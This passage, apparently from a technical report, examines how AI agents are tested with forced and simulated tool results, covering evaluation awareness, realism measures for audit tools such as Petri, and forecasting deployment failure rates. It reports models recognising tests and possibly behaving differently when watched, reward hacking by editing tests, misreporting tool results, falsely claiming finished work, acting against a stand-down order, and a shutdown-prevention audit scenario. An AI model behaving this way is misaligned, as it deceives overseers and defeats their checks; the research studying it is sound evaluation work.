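A simulator could return "unspecified" to the harness instead of inventing a decisive value. The harness would then end the run before the agent received anything and mark the run void, and the evaluator would learn which fact was missing.

Lost runs are only part of the problem. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the scenario leaves the refund's status open, and that a careful agent checks it in 36 of 40 runs while a careless one checks it in 4.

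| | Careful agent | Careless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that end as void | 36 | 4 |
| Runs left to judge | 4 | 36 |
| What happened in those runs | The agent skipped the check | The agent skipped the check |

The evaluator would judge the careful agent only by its four careless runs. This is a worse form of the bias from dropping unfired runs, because here good behaviour causes the run to be dropped. When a run is void, the evaluator should add the missing value to the scenario and repeat the test for every agent, including those that never asked for the value.

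The method also depends on the simulator detecting that a value is missing. A model that overlooks facts in its own prompt, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did with task T-002, may also overlook missing ones. Ordinary code can check for a fixed list of decisive values more reliably. If the agent asks for the refund's status and the scenario has no entry for it, the code ends the run without calling a model.

### Logging where each value came from

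Another option is to let the simulator invent values but record the origin of each one. For a status check, the log could look like this:

| Value in the response | Origin |
|---|---|
| Order L-2207 | The agent's call |
| $80 | The scenario |
| Refund number RF-58213 | Invented, then saved for later responses |
| Status "refunded" | Invented |

After the run, the evaluator checks whether the verdict depends on any value marked as invented. Here it depends on the status but not the refund number, so this run can't count for or against the agent without further work.

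The simulator may make mistakes if it labels its own values. A program can do some of the labeling by searching the scenario, the state and the agent's calls for each value. It will wrongly flag as invented some values that the simulator correctly calculated, such as a total of $160 for two refunds. It can also miss an invented "refunded" if that word appears elsewhere in the scenario. People still need to review the decisive cases, but that takes far less reading than going through every full transcript.

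Like the log of injected faults, this one must stay out of the agent's prompt, because a status marked "invented" would reveal the test.

### Testing every admissible value

Trying the alternatives is the most direct way to find out whether an invented value affects the verdict. After the timeout, the first refund may have gone through, may never have run, or may still be in progress. The evaluator repeats the test for each possibility and compares the verdicts. If the agent passes every time, for instance because it checks the status and hands unclear cases to a human, the verdict doesn't depend on the missing fact. If the verdict changes, the evaluator should report a result for each value instead of an average.

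The number of versions grows quickly. If the scenario also leaves open whether the lamp arrived within the 30-day limit and whether the payment system recognises repeated requests, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions. At 40 runs each, the evaluator needs 480 runs. The evaluator can keep this manageable by leaving out filler and dropping combinations that can't reach the timeout, such as those in which the lamp arrived outside the 30-day limit.

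Evaluators can also save work by running the agent once up to the call whose response depends on the open value, saving the conversation and the state, and continuing from there with each alternative. The continuations share the same beginning, so a difference between them is less likely to come from the agent's earlier choices. Each alternative still needs several runs.

Sometimes the evaluator can rescore existing transcripts instead of running the agent again. In the first example, the agent retried before it received anything that depended on the missing value. If `issue_refund` returns the same confirmation to the retry whether or not the first refund went through, the evaluator can score the same 40 transcripts under both assumptions. The agent fails none of the 40 runs if the first refund never happened and all 40 if it went through. Those two figures replace the 75%. If the shop's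 payment records later show how often a refund goes through before a timeout, the evaluator can use that share as *p* in the formula.

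## Can agents tell simulated tool responses from real ones?

A simulated response can fit the scenario and still look artificial. Suppose a refund test uses the order number `ORDER-123` and the customer name "Test User", and gives two status checks made a minute apart the same timestamp. An agent that takes these details as signs of a test may check the refund's status more carefully than it would in a real shop, and so pass the test despite being less careful with real customers. The test can also make an agent look less careful than it is, because an agent that believes no real money is involved may see no harm in retrying.

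Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Tests of rare tool results seem especially likely to trigger it, because the fault is unusual by design and often appears in a small made-up environment with one customer and one order.

### Clocks and placeholder names

Some cues come from tool results. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), agents looked after the crew of a simulated habitat. In early experiments, they worked out that it was a simulation. Their reports mentioned placeholder names and sensor timestamps that counted up from zero. Two readings taken during the same watch could also have the same timestamp.

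The researchers corrected these details and made each tool call advance the simulated clock slightly. In the 672 episodes they then analysed, only three reports contained a word like "simulation", and none of the three claimed that the agent was in a simulation. The researchers caution that the corrections changed what the agents wrote, but the agents may still not have taken the habitat to be real.

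A clock that moves with each tool call can suggest to an agent that its environment is simulated. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, has a separate label for agents that treat their environment as simulated but don't suspect an evaluation. They mostly do so because they notice such a clock.

### Petri, where one model writes another's tool results

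Much of the evidence on evaluation awareness in simulated settings comes from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool for auditing how models behave. A researcher describes a scenario in a short seed instruction. An auditor model then writes the system prompt and user messages for the model under test (the target), invents its tools, and makes up a result for each tool call. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript.

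In the refund example, the seed could specify that the payment tool times out after sending the money. The auditor would invent the shop, define `issue_refund`, write the timeout message and answer any later status check. Because the auditor generates all of this freely, it can also invent decisive values. Early versions of the auditor gave tools vague names, such as `process_financial_data`, that didn't indicate how the tools might work.

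Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, introduced two changes meant to make audits more realistic. A classifier, itself a prompted model, now checks each of the auditor's actions before the target receives it and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. Anthropic also revised the seeds by hand, because vague ones had led the auditor to fill in unrealistic details. On Claude models, the two changes together lowered stated evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3% relative to the old version. The classifier alone lowered it by 37.2% and the revised seeds alone by 21.7%.

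Following Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic separates cues in the task from cues in the environment. Inconsistent tool responses are environment cues, which an evaluator can fix without changing the test. A timeout on a refund is part of the task, so a classifier that replaced it with a confirmation would make the run more ordinary but remove the rare result the test was meant to force.

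In Petri 2.0, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative after the changes to make its tests more realistic. When Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found that opportunities to misbehave now came later and among mundane material, so some models missed them. An evaluator who makes a test more realistic should therefore recount how many runs reach the branch.

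### The realism win rate

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, therefore measured whether a model could pick out the test when asked. A judge model ranks two transcripts by realism, one from an audit and one from real use. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the audit as more realistic. If the judge can't tell them apart, the rate should be about 50%.

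The March 2026 study used five coding scenarios. In each, a user asks the target to make a failing test pass without changing the test, but the test contains a condition that no correct code can meet. A target that changes the test anyway is reward hacking, which means it appears to succeed without doing the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and judge.

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. Across 50 audits per condition, the realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge still identified the audit in about two thirds of pairs.

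The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Awareness may have little influence on this behaviour, or the improved audits may still have been recognisable enough for any influence to persist. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in. Also, if about half the audits contained reward hacking, 50 per condition would be too few to reliably detect a difference of 20 percentage points. When the target was the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, reward hacking rose slightly, but the error bars were large.

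In its stated reasons, the judge called the audits "too clean" much less often with the library, but it cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often. Kissane and colleagues think the richer environments were harder for the auditor to keep track of. That fits the EnvSimBench results, in which models lost track of the state as the number of changes grew.

The library helped little when the scenario was itself suspicious. In an audit where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near 0% with the library. Rewriting the seed alone raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library then raised it to 19.3%.

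### Rewriting each response and using a real harness

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two further methods. The first, critique refinement, applies to everything the auditor writes, including tool results:

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as the response to a status check.
2. A second instance of the target model explains how to make the draft look more like real use.
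3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. Another instance of the target model compares the old and new versions and keeps the more realistic one.

In the main experiment, the auditor developed four drafts in parallel, each with two rounds of revision, and the four winners then competed.

The second method, DISH, runs the target inside a real coding harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The target gets the harness's own system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders, but the auditor still writes the tool results. AISI had earlier built a more realistic harness on top of Petri, described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Anthropic has since presented DISH as an add-on to Petri.

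The realism win rates were as follows, with each target model acting as its own judge:

| Target | 149 mixed scenarios: ordinary Petri | With critique refinement | 24 coding scenarios: ordinary Petri | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

With DISH, only the gains for Sonnet and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Combining both methods gave the highest rate for every target in the coding scenarios. Using the target as both critic and judge could have inflated the gains, but both methods still did better than ordinary Petri when Ahlqvist and colleagues used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as judges instead.

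Critique refinement lowered stated awareness for all four targets, although GPT-5.5 had little to begin with. DISH left stated awareness roughly unchanged.

Critique refinement would raise the cost of an audit of Sonnet 4.6 from $0.93 to about $19, even with efficient caching. It also made audits follow their instructions less closely, most of all for GPT-5.5, where the score for following the seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73. For a refund test, an evaluator could apply the method only to filler and keep the timeout and the refund's true status fixed.

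Improving only one part of an audit may not make the whole audit seem more realistic. In *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, researchers gave the auditor a model that imitates the messages of real chatbot users. This raised the win rate from 23% to 47%, close to chance, when the judge saw only the first user message, but didn't improve it when the judge saw whole transcripts. The judge cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of cases instead of 21%, but it still often objected to the harmful subject and the overly neat story.

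These audits tested whether a model tells users what they want to hear, so they contain no direct evidence about tools. They do suggest that a perfectly worded timeout message won't make a test much more convincing if the rest of the simulated shop is implausible.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting differently

There is strong evidence that models can tell audits from real use. When GPT-5.5 judged pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, it picked out the audit in 99% of pairs with ordinary Petri and in 94% after critique refinement. But an agent in the middle of a run has a harder task than the judge, which has two complete transcripts to compare and only has to decide which one is the test. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat the realism win rate as closer to an upper bound on awareness.

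An audit can have a high win rate even if its transcript looks different from the real one. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the audit to be the real transcript in 66% of pairs with ordinary Petri and 83% after refinement. If the transcripts were indistinguishable, it would have chosen the audit about half the time, so its choices must have depended on some difference that it wrongly treated as a sign of the real transcript.

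Stated suspicion is a lower bound on actual suspicion, because a model may not state its suspicion and some developers hide part of the model's reasoning. In an experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, eleven rounds of critique refinement were followed by a drop in the model's average score for stated awareness from 0.19 to below 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the model still identified the audit in 89% of pairs.

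The evidence on how suspicion affects behaviour is the weakest. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it said it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they stated suspicion. These correlations don't show that suspicion made the models safer, because an obviously dangerous instruction could make a model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse. In one episode, though, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, then guessed that the test called for pouring a liquid and poured it.

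Critique refinement also changed behaviour, raising scores for concerning behaviour in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and lowering them in GPT-5.5. But it changed the scenarios too, making them longer and more gradual and putting less pressure on the target. In one ordinary audit, GPT-5.5 monitored a power station, found evidence of falsified emissions reports and sent an alert to the regulator against a direct order to stand down. In the refined version, emissions stayed within the permitted limits and nobody gave such an order, so GPT-5.5 raised a single alert through the authorised channel. Because the situations differed, the comparison can't show whether GPT-5.5 thought either one was a test.

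A cleaner experiment would vary only the cues and keep the refund scenario and its fault the same. One group of runs would use `ORDER-123` and a frozen clock, and the other would use `L-2207` and a plausible clock. If the agent checked the status more often in the first group, the cues would be the likely cause.

Removing all suspicion from a test might still not reproduce deployment, because agents can mistake real use for a test. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently classified genuine coding sessions as tests. An agent might also suspect a test when a real payment times out.

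### Do the tool results give the test away?

Most of these comparisons use whole transcripts, so a judge may be reacting to the story, the user or the system prompt. Guo and colleagues compared tool results alone. People often mistook the simulated result for the real one, but they judged single responses outside any run.

Ahlqvist and colleagues came closest to isolating tool results in a full run. They took the opening message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions and had the auditor simulate the rest. The judge compared each simulated session with the real one for the same task, both cut off before the user's second message. With DISH, the system prompt and tool definitions also came from the real harness, so the two sessions could differ mainly in the tool results and the agent's responses to them.

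For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the win rate stayed below 20% with either method alone, so the judge still identified the simulated session in more than four out of five pairs. This suggests but doesn't prove that the judge recognized the simulation from its tool results. The original sessions may have used a different model or harness version, and either difference could also have helped the judge tell the sessions apart.

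The measure also gave inconsistent results on these tasks. In an experiment with Opus 4.7 and several auditor set-ups, the judge preferred DISH to ordinary Petri in 59.2% of direct comparisons. But against the real sessions, DISH's win rate was 13.6%, lower than ordinary Petri's 15.8%.

A more direct test would show a model one tool result at a time and ask for the probability that the result is simulated. Ahlqvist and colleagues wrote a prompt for this, but their main results don't include the model's accuracy. OpenAI has used a discriminator on simulated tools in its work on simulating deployment.

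The camera images in *SayDo* are not photorealistic, yet models rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated. They said they suspected they were being evaluated in 6% of the hazardous episodes where they received feedback from the robot, compared with 19% of those that consisted of a single exchange. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the rates are weak evidence about other models.

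An evaluator can also use less simulated text. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes audits in which the auditor continues a real coding session. For the refund, the agent could work with a sandboxed copy of the payment system until it calls `issue_refund`, and the interception layer could then return a timeout message copied from the shop's logs. The timestamps have to match the message, though. If the message gives a thirty-second wait but the next timestamp is only one second later, the agent has a reason to doubt the timeout.

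## How well do forced and simulated tests predict behaviour in deployment?

A forced test measures how often an agent fails after it receives a particular tool result. To predict how often the agent will fail with real customers, the evaluator also needs to know how often that result occurs in deployment. A forced test can't show this because the evaluator decides when the result occurs.

### From one branch to the total failure rate

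Suppose the evaluator sorts an agent's runs by the branch they reach, with one group for runs in which nothing unusual happens. If a share *f_b* of runs reach branch *b*, and the agent fails in a share *q_b* of those, then

total failure rate = Σ *f_b* × *q_b*, summed over all branches.

For example, the refund agent might mishandle 40% of timeouts and encounter a timeout in 0.2% of its runs. Timeouts would then cause 8 failures per 10,000 runs (0.002 × 0.4 = 0.0008). If timeouts actually occur in 2% of runs, they would cause 80. The estimate would therefore be too low by a factor of ten, even if the 40% is accurate.

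Each run must belong to exactly one group. A run in which both the refund and the status check time out needs its own group, or the sum will count it twice.

The sum should also include the ordinary runs. If the agent fails in 1% of the other 99.8%, they add about 100 failures per 10,000 runs, far more than the timeouts do. The timeouts may still deserve attention, because a duplicate refund costs more than a clumsy answer. Multiplying each term by the cost of a failure accounts for this difference. For example, eight duplicate refunds per 10,000 runs cost the shop $640.

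The frequency of a fault in deployment is usually harder to estimate than the agent's failure rate when the fault occurs. An evaluator can force 30 timeouts in an afternoon, and if the agent fails in 12 of those runs, its estimated failure rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 23% to 59%. If 1,000 logged runs contain two timeouts, the estimated frequency is 0.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.02% to 0.7%. Even if the 40% were exact, timeouts could add anywhere from 1 to 29 failures per 10,000 runs, and more forced runs wouldn't narrow that range.

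### Where frequencies could come from

The best source for how often a branch occurs is the deployed agent's own logs. Before a launch, a company can use logs from the model being replaced, but the frequency depends partly on the agent. On the same banking tasks in *BankerToolBench*, the share of tool calls that failed ranged from 2.3% for GPT-5.4 to 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The harness also affects how well these tests predict deployment. *Same Error, Different Recovery* lists several frameworks that intervene after a tool fails. LangChain provides retry code, and a plugin for Google's ADK gives the model guidance and allows up to three retries. Because of such retries, far fewer failures may reach the model than occur at the tool, so the evaluator has to count the ones that reach the model.

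Some published data come from real use, but none show how often a refund call times out. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* draws on monitoring data from more than a thousand customers. In February 2026, 5% of their calls to language models returned an error, and 60% of those errors were rate limits. In March, 2% returned an error, and almost a third of those were rate limits. Rate-limit errors fell from 3% of calls to under 0.7% in a month. These figures cover calls to models, not tools. If tool faults vary as much, a frequency measured in one month could be wrong by a factor of four in the next.

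To estimate how often timeouts occur, an evaluator could start with how long calls take. According to *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent traces, 4.9% of Claude's tool calls and 3.1% of Codex's lasted more than a minute. A harness with a one-minute limit would have timed out all of these calls. Most of the calls were to coding tools such as the command line, so the percentages don't apply to a payment system.

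Public logs would allow a direct count of rare tool results. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) released almost 18,000 real coding sessions with 2 million tool calls and the values they returned. A result that occurs once in 1,000 calls should appear there about 2,000 times. The developers all chose to publish their sessions, and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, so the counts would describe early adopters of a few products.

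Bug reports can show which faults exist, which helps an evaluator decide what to put in a fault plan. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) sorts 833 discussions of faults in MCP servers into 73 types, and a survey of 55 developers confirmed that all the broader categories occur in practice. Bug reports can't give a fault rate per call, because they don't record the calls that succeed.

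Outsiders can also test live servers, but only in ways that do no harm. *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (2026) collected 21 failures by sending harmless invalid calls to ten servers. The study didn't exhaust any quotas, try to change any data or provoke an outage, so its sample contains no rate limits, timeouts or half-finished writes, which are the results for which an agent's decision whether to retry matters most.

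### Why the forced failure rate may not carry over

Even if we know exactly how often timeouts occur, the 40% may be wrong for real ones. One reason is that real faults come in clusters. Datadog describes how a burst of requests can use up a quota shared by a whole organisation. Agents then retry, which adds to the load and can turn a brief limit into a lasting failure. A hundred copies of the same agent retrying at once might keep a real service down, but retries in a forced test don't have this effect.

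The harness's retries also help less when faults cluster. If 1% of calls fail independently, a first attempt and three retries all fail once in 100 million calls. During an outage, all four attempts fail. The faults that reach the model in deployment are therefore mostly lasting ones, even if most faults at the tool are brief.

A cluster of faults can also remove the agent's means of recovery. Suppose a forced test makes `issue_refund` time out but leaves the status tool working, and the agent fails in 20% of runs. In a real outage, the status tool may be down too, and the agent might fail 80% of the time. If half of all real timeouts happen during outages, the agent fails in 50% of the timeouts it meets in deployment. The evaluator can correct for this by treating "timeout" and "timeout with the status tool down" as separate branches, each with its own frequency.

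A real fault can also last much longer than one call, and ToolMaze's agents recovered far less often from permanent faults than from brief ones. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study of MCP servers on the public internet, found that 193 of 464 servers were unreachable about three days after an earlier check. Many were temporary installations on shared hosting, so commercial services are probably more stable. But retrying would not have helped an agent that depended on one of the 193.

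Silent faults can also persist. Jiang and colleagues describe a real conversation from Keeta's food-delivery service, in which a customer in Saudi Arabia had paid for an order that was never confirmed. The tool that identifies the relevant order returned an older one from a different restaurant. When the customer corrected the agent, it called the tool again and got the same old order. The agent acknowledged the correction, but the next card on the customer's screen still showed the wrong order, and the customer confirmed it. A third call returned the old order again, and the agent passed the case to a human without ever checking the right one. In a test that altered only the first response, the second call would have returned the correct order.

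The agent's earlier steps also matter. Timeouts might be most common on busy evenings, when customers are impatient and conversations are already long. A test that always forces the timeout on the second call of a simple scenario doesn't cover those conditions, but one that starts from recorded conversations would.

### OpenAI's replay of real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for forecasting a new model's behaviour from conversations with its predecessor. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

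1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations, without identifying details.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
3. Let the new model write the next response.
4. Use a grader, itself a language model, to count known kinds of misbehaviour, and search the responses for new kinds. The share of responses with each kind is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

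The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. They revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the release but finalised them before looking at the production results.

The main comparison covers nine kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or extremism, over three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%). The baseline, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7 (54%).

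Three of the baseline's six misses were for extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the baseline predicted no change. Without extremism, the baseline is right in 7 of 10 cases and the method compared with it is right in 9. This advantage is based on few cases, none of which involves a tool.

Some of the other categories do involve tools or claims about completed work. The rates for GPT-5.4 per 100,000 responses were:

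| Behaviour | Previous model's real rate | Forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished work that isn't done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. The last was too low by a factor of 21 and predicted a fall when the rate rose. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of that model's simulated conversations would have found it before release. The method can therefore discover a tool-related behaviour in one release and badly misjudge its frequency in another.

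OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor was about as accurate. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate than this assumption, but the test didn't support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate mainly where behaviour changed, coming closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5. It also came closer than the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories, but the team corrected an error in that baseline after inspecting the results and doesn't treat the comparison as confirmatory.

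To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users and model were the same as in production, so any difference had to come from the simulated environment. That environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers mainly suspect a technical difference in how they ran the model, which they have since fixed. Even so, the result suggests that in tests that depend on tool results, a small mismatch in the environment can matter more than a change in what users ask.

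Replaying real conversations also removes many signs of a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in every group of conventional evaluations.

### Tool results for replayed coding sessions

The hardest problem in replaying an agent's session is that its tool calls depend on files and services that have since changed. ChatGPT conversations mostly avoid this problem. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could also cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools when they replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.5 was the agent in the replays, replacing GPT-5.4 from the original sessions.

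The simulator had four aids:

- The original session. If the new agent makes the same call, it can get the same result, including a service failure that happened at the time.
- A copy of the code as it was during the session. The simulator can run the agent's commands there and return the real output, unless they need the network or other outside data.
- A searchable collection of tool calls and responses from other sessions.
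- Read-only access to network services, to find out what a request would probably have returned.

A second model then received the shared beginning of a session with two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated continuation in 11.6% of pairs without the aids and in 49.5%, close to chance, with all four. Each aid the team tested helped on its own, and combining them helped more.

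The measure is similar to the realism win rate used for audits, where simulated sessions mostly scored far below 50%. OpenAI's simulator had a large advantage because it could copy or compute many results that an auditor has to make up. The 49.5% also depends on the judge model. The team improved the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, but a stronger judge might still have found differences.

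The figure is a poor measure of how well the simulator handles rare results. If one session in 1,000 contains an unusual fault and the simulator gets all of those sessions wrong, the rate drops by at most 0.05 percentage points. A continuation that looks real can also contain a wrong decisive value.

In a second check, GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions with simulated tools and misbehaved about as often as it had in the real ones. This supports using the simulator to test for common kinds of misbehaviour. Neither check compared the agent's response to a forced fault with its response to the same fault in real use.

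### Why replay seldom reaches rare branches

A random sample of real conversations contains each situation about as often as it occurs in use, so the forecasts need no separate estimate of frequency, but they miss rare events. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

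The timeout in the refund example is common enough to study this way. If it occurs in 0.2% of refund conversations, 200,000 of them contain about 400 timeouts. But a tool result that occurs once in 100,000 sessions would appear an average of only 1.2 times in a sample the size of OpenAI's coding experiment, and about 30% of samples that size would not contain it.

Replay can also miss a fault that occurred in the original conversation. Suppose the old agent's refund call timed out in the part that the new model rewrites. The simulator can return the same timeout if the new model makes the same call. But the method simulates only one response, so if the new model first asks the customer a question, its response may end before it makes the call. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but those experiments weren't about recovering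 from faults.

They suggest stratified sampling as a way to study rare failures, which means deliberately drawing more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for it afterwards. For the refund, an evaluator could search one million logged conversations and find 2,000 with a timeout. The evaluator then replays 300 of those and 300 others. If the new model fails in 120 of the first group and 3 of the second, the estimated total failure rate is

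0.002 × 0.40 + 0.998 × 0.01 = 1.08%.

This is the formula from the beginning, with the frequencies taken from the logs and the failure rates from the replays. A random sample of 600 conversations would have contained about one timeout. The timeouts in the logs also occurred under real conditions, such as a status tool being down at the same time.

The logs don't contain results that have never occurred or tools that didn't exist yet. Past frequencies may also become outdated. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks.

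Evaluators outside the company rarely have such logs. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. They caution that public data would need separate testing for agents that use tools.

### Simulation scores and customer ratings at Keeta

Keeta's CARE system offers a rare comparison between a fully simulated test and real use. Each of six versions ran the same 559 simulated cases, then served some real customers for one to two weeks while GPT-5.4 served the others. Jiang and colleagues measured satisfaction as the share of ratings that were four or five stars out of five.

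| Version | Simulated cases passed | Simulated runs with a confirmed error | Satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.00% | 6.42% | −4.57 points |
| V1 | 93.12% | 4.35% | −8.02 points |
| V2 | 94.58% | 4.72% | −4.87 points |
| V3 | 95.30% | 4.47% | −3.13 points |
| V4 | 95.17% | 4.11% | +0.34 points |
| V5 | 94.10% | 1.97% | +1.73 points |

In three of the five updates, the pass rate and customer satisfaction moved in opposite directions. V5 passed about six fewer cases than V4, yet it had the highest customer satisfaction of any version relative to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 passed more cases than any version, but its ratings were not clearly better than those of the last two versions.

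Noise could explain much of this. The best and worst pass rates differ by only about 13 cases. Few customers leave a rating, and V5's lead of 1.73 points isn't statistically significant (p = 0.47), which implies a 95% interval from about −3 to +6 points. The correlation between the two columns is 0.52, but with only six versions, the true value could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.9. A larger difference in the simulated test might still predict a difference in ratings. The untrained base model passed only 79% of the cases, but it never served customers, so it has no ratings to compare.

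The frequency formula suggests another reason for the mismatch. Keeta writes a test case for each branch in its policy, so a rare situation can count as much as a common one. Real traffic is very uneven, and one type of problem made up 37.8% of conversations in an early sample. A new version that fails several rare cases but improves slightly on the common one could score lower on the test and still satisfy more customers.

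Satisfaction ratings also depend on more than how the agent handles faults. Jiang and colleagues point out that late couriers, the refund policy and the food itself affect them. Customers also notice tone and politeness, which the pass rule does not cover. A customer may give five stars to an agent that wrongly promised a refund, because they rate it before learning that the money won't arrive. In V5's period, satisfaction was 5.87 points above GPT-5.4's for complaints about food quality and 3.29 points below it for refunds and compensation, though each group had few ratings.

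Keeta's engineers also fixed defects in the harness between versions. Each fix applied to both models at once, so Jiang and colleagues consider the comparison within a period unaffected. But a fix could have helped one model more than the other, and the fixes make it harder to attribute the trend across versions to training.

The share of runs with errors seems to fit the ratings somewhat better. To decide on new versions, Keeta averages the pass rate and the share of runs without a confirmed error. This combined score rose with every update, and satisfaction rose with every update but the first. However, because both improved over the same few months, they would look related whether or not the score predicts satisfaction.

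Jiang and colleagues don't claim that the pass rate predicts satisfaction, and they haven't yet measured how closely the simulator matches production. After the launch, the shop could check the refund test directly by tracking second refunds instead of star ratings. It could count the real timeouts in its logs, use its payment records to find how many led to a second refund, and compare that share with the 40% from the forced test.
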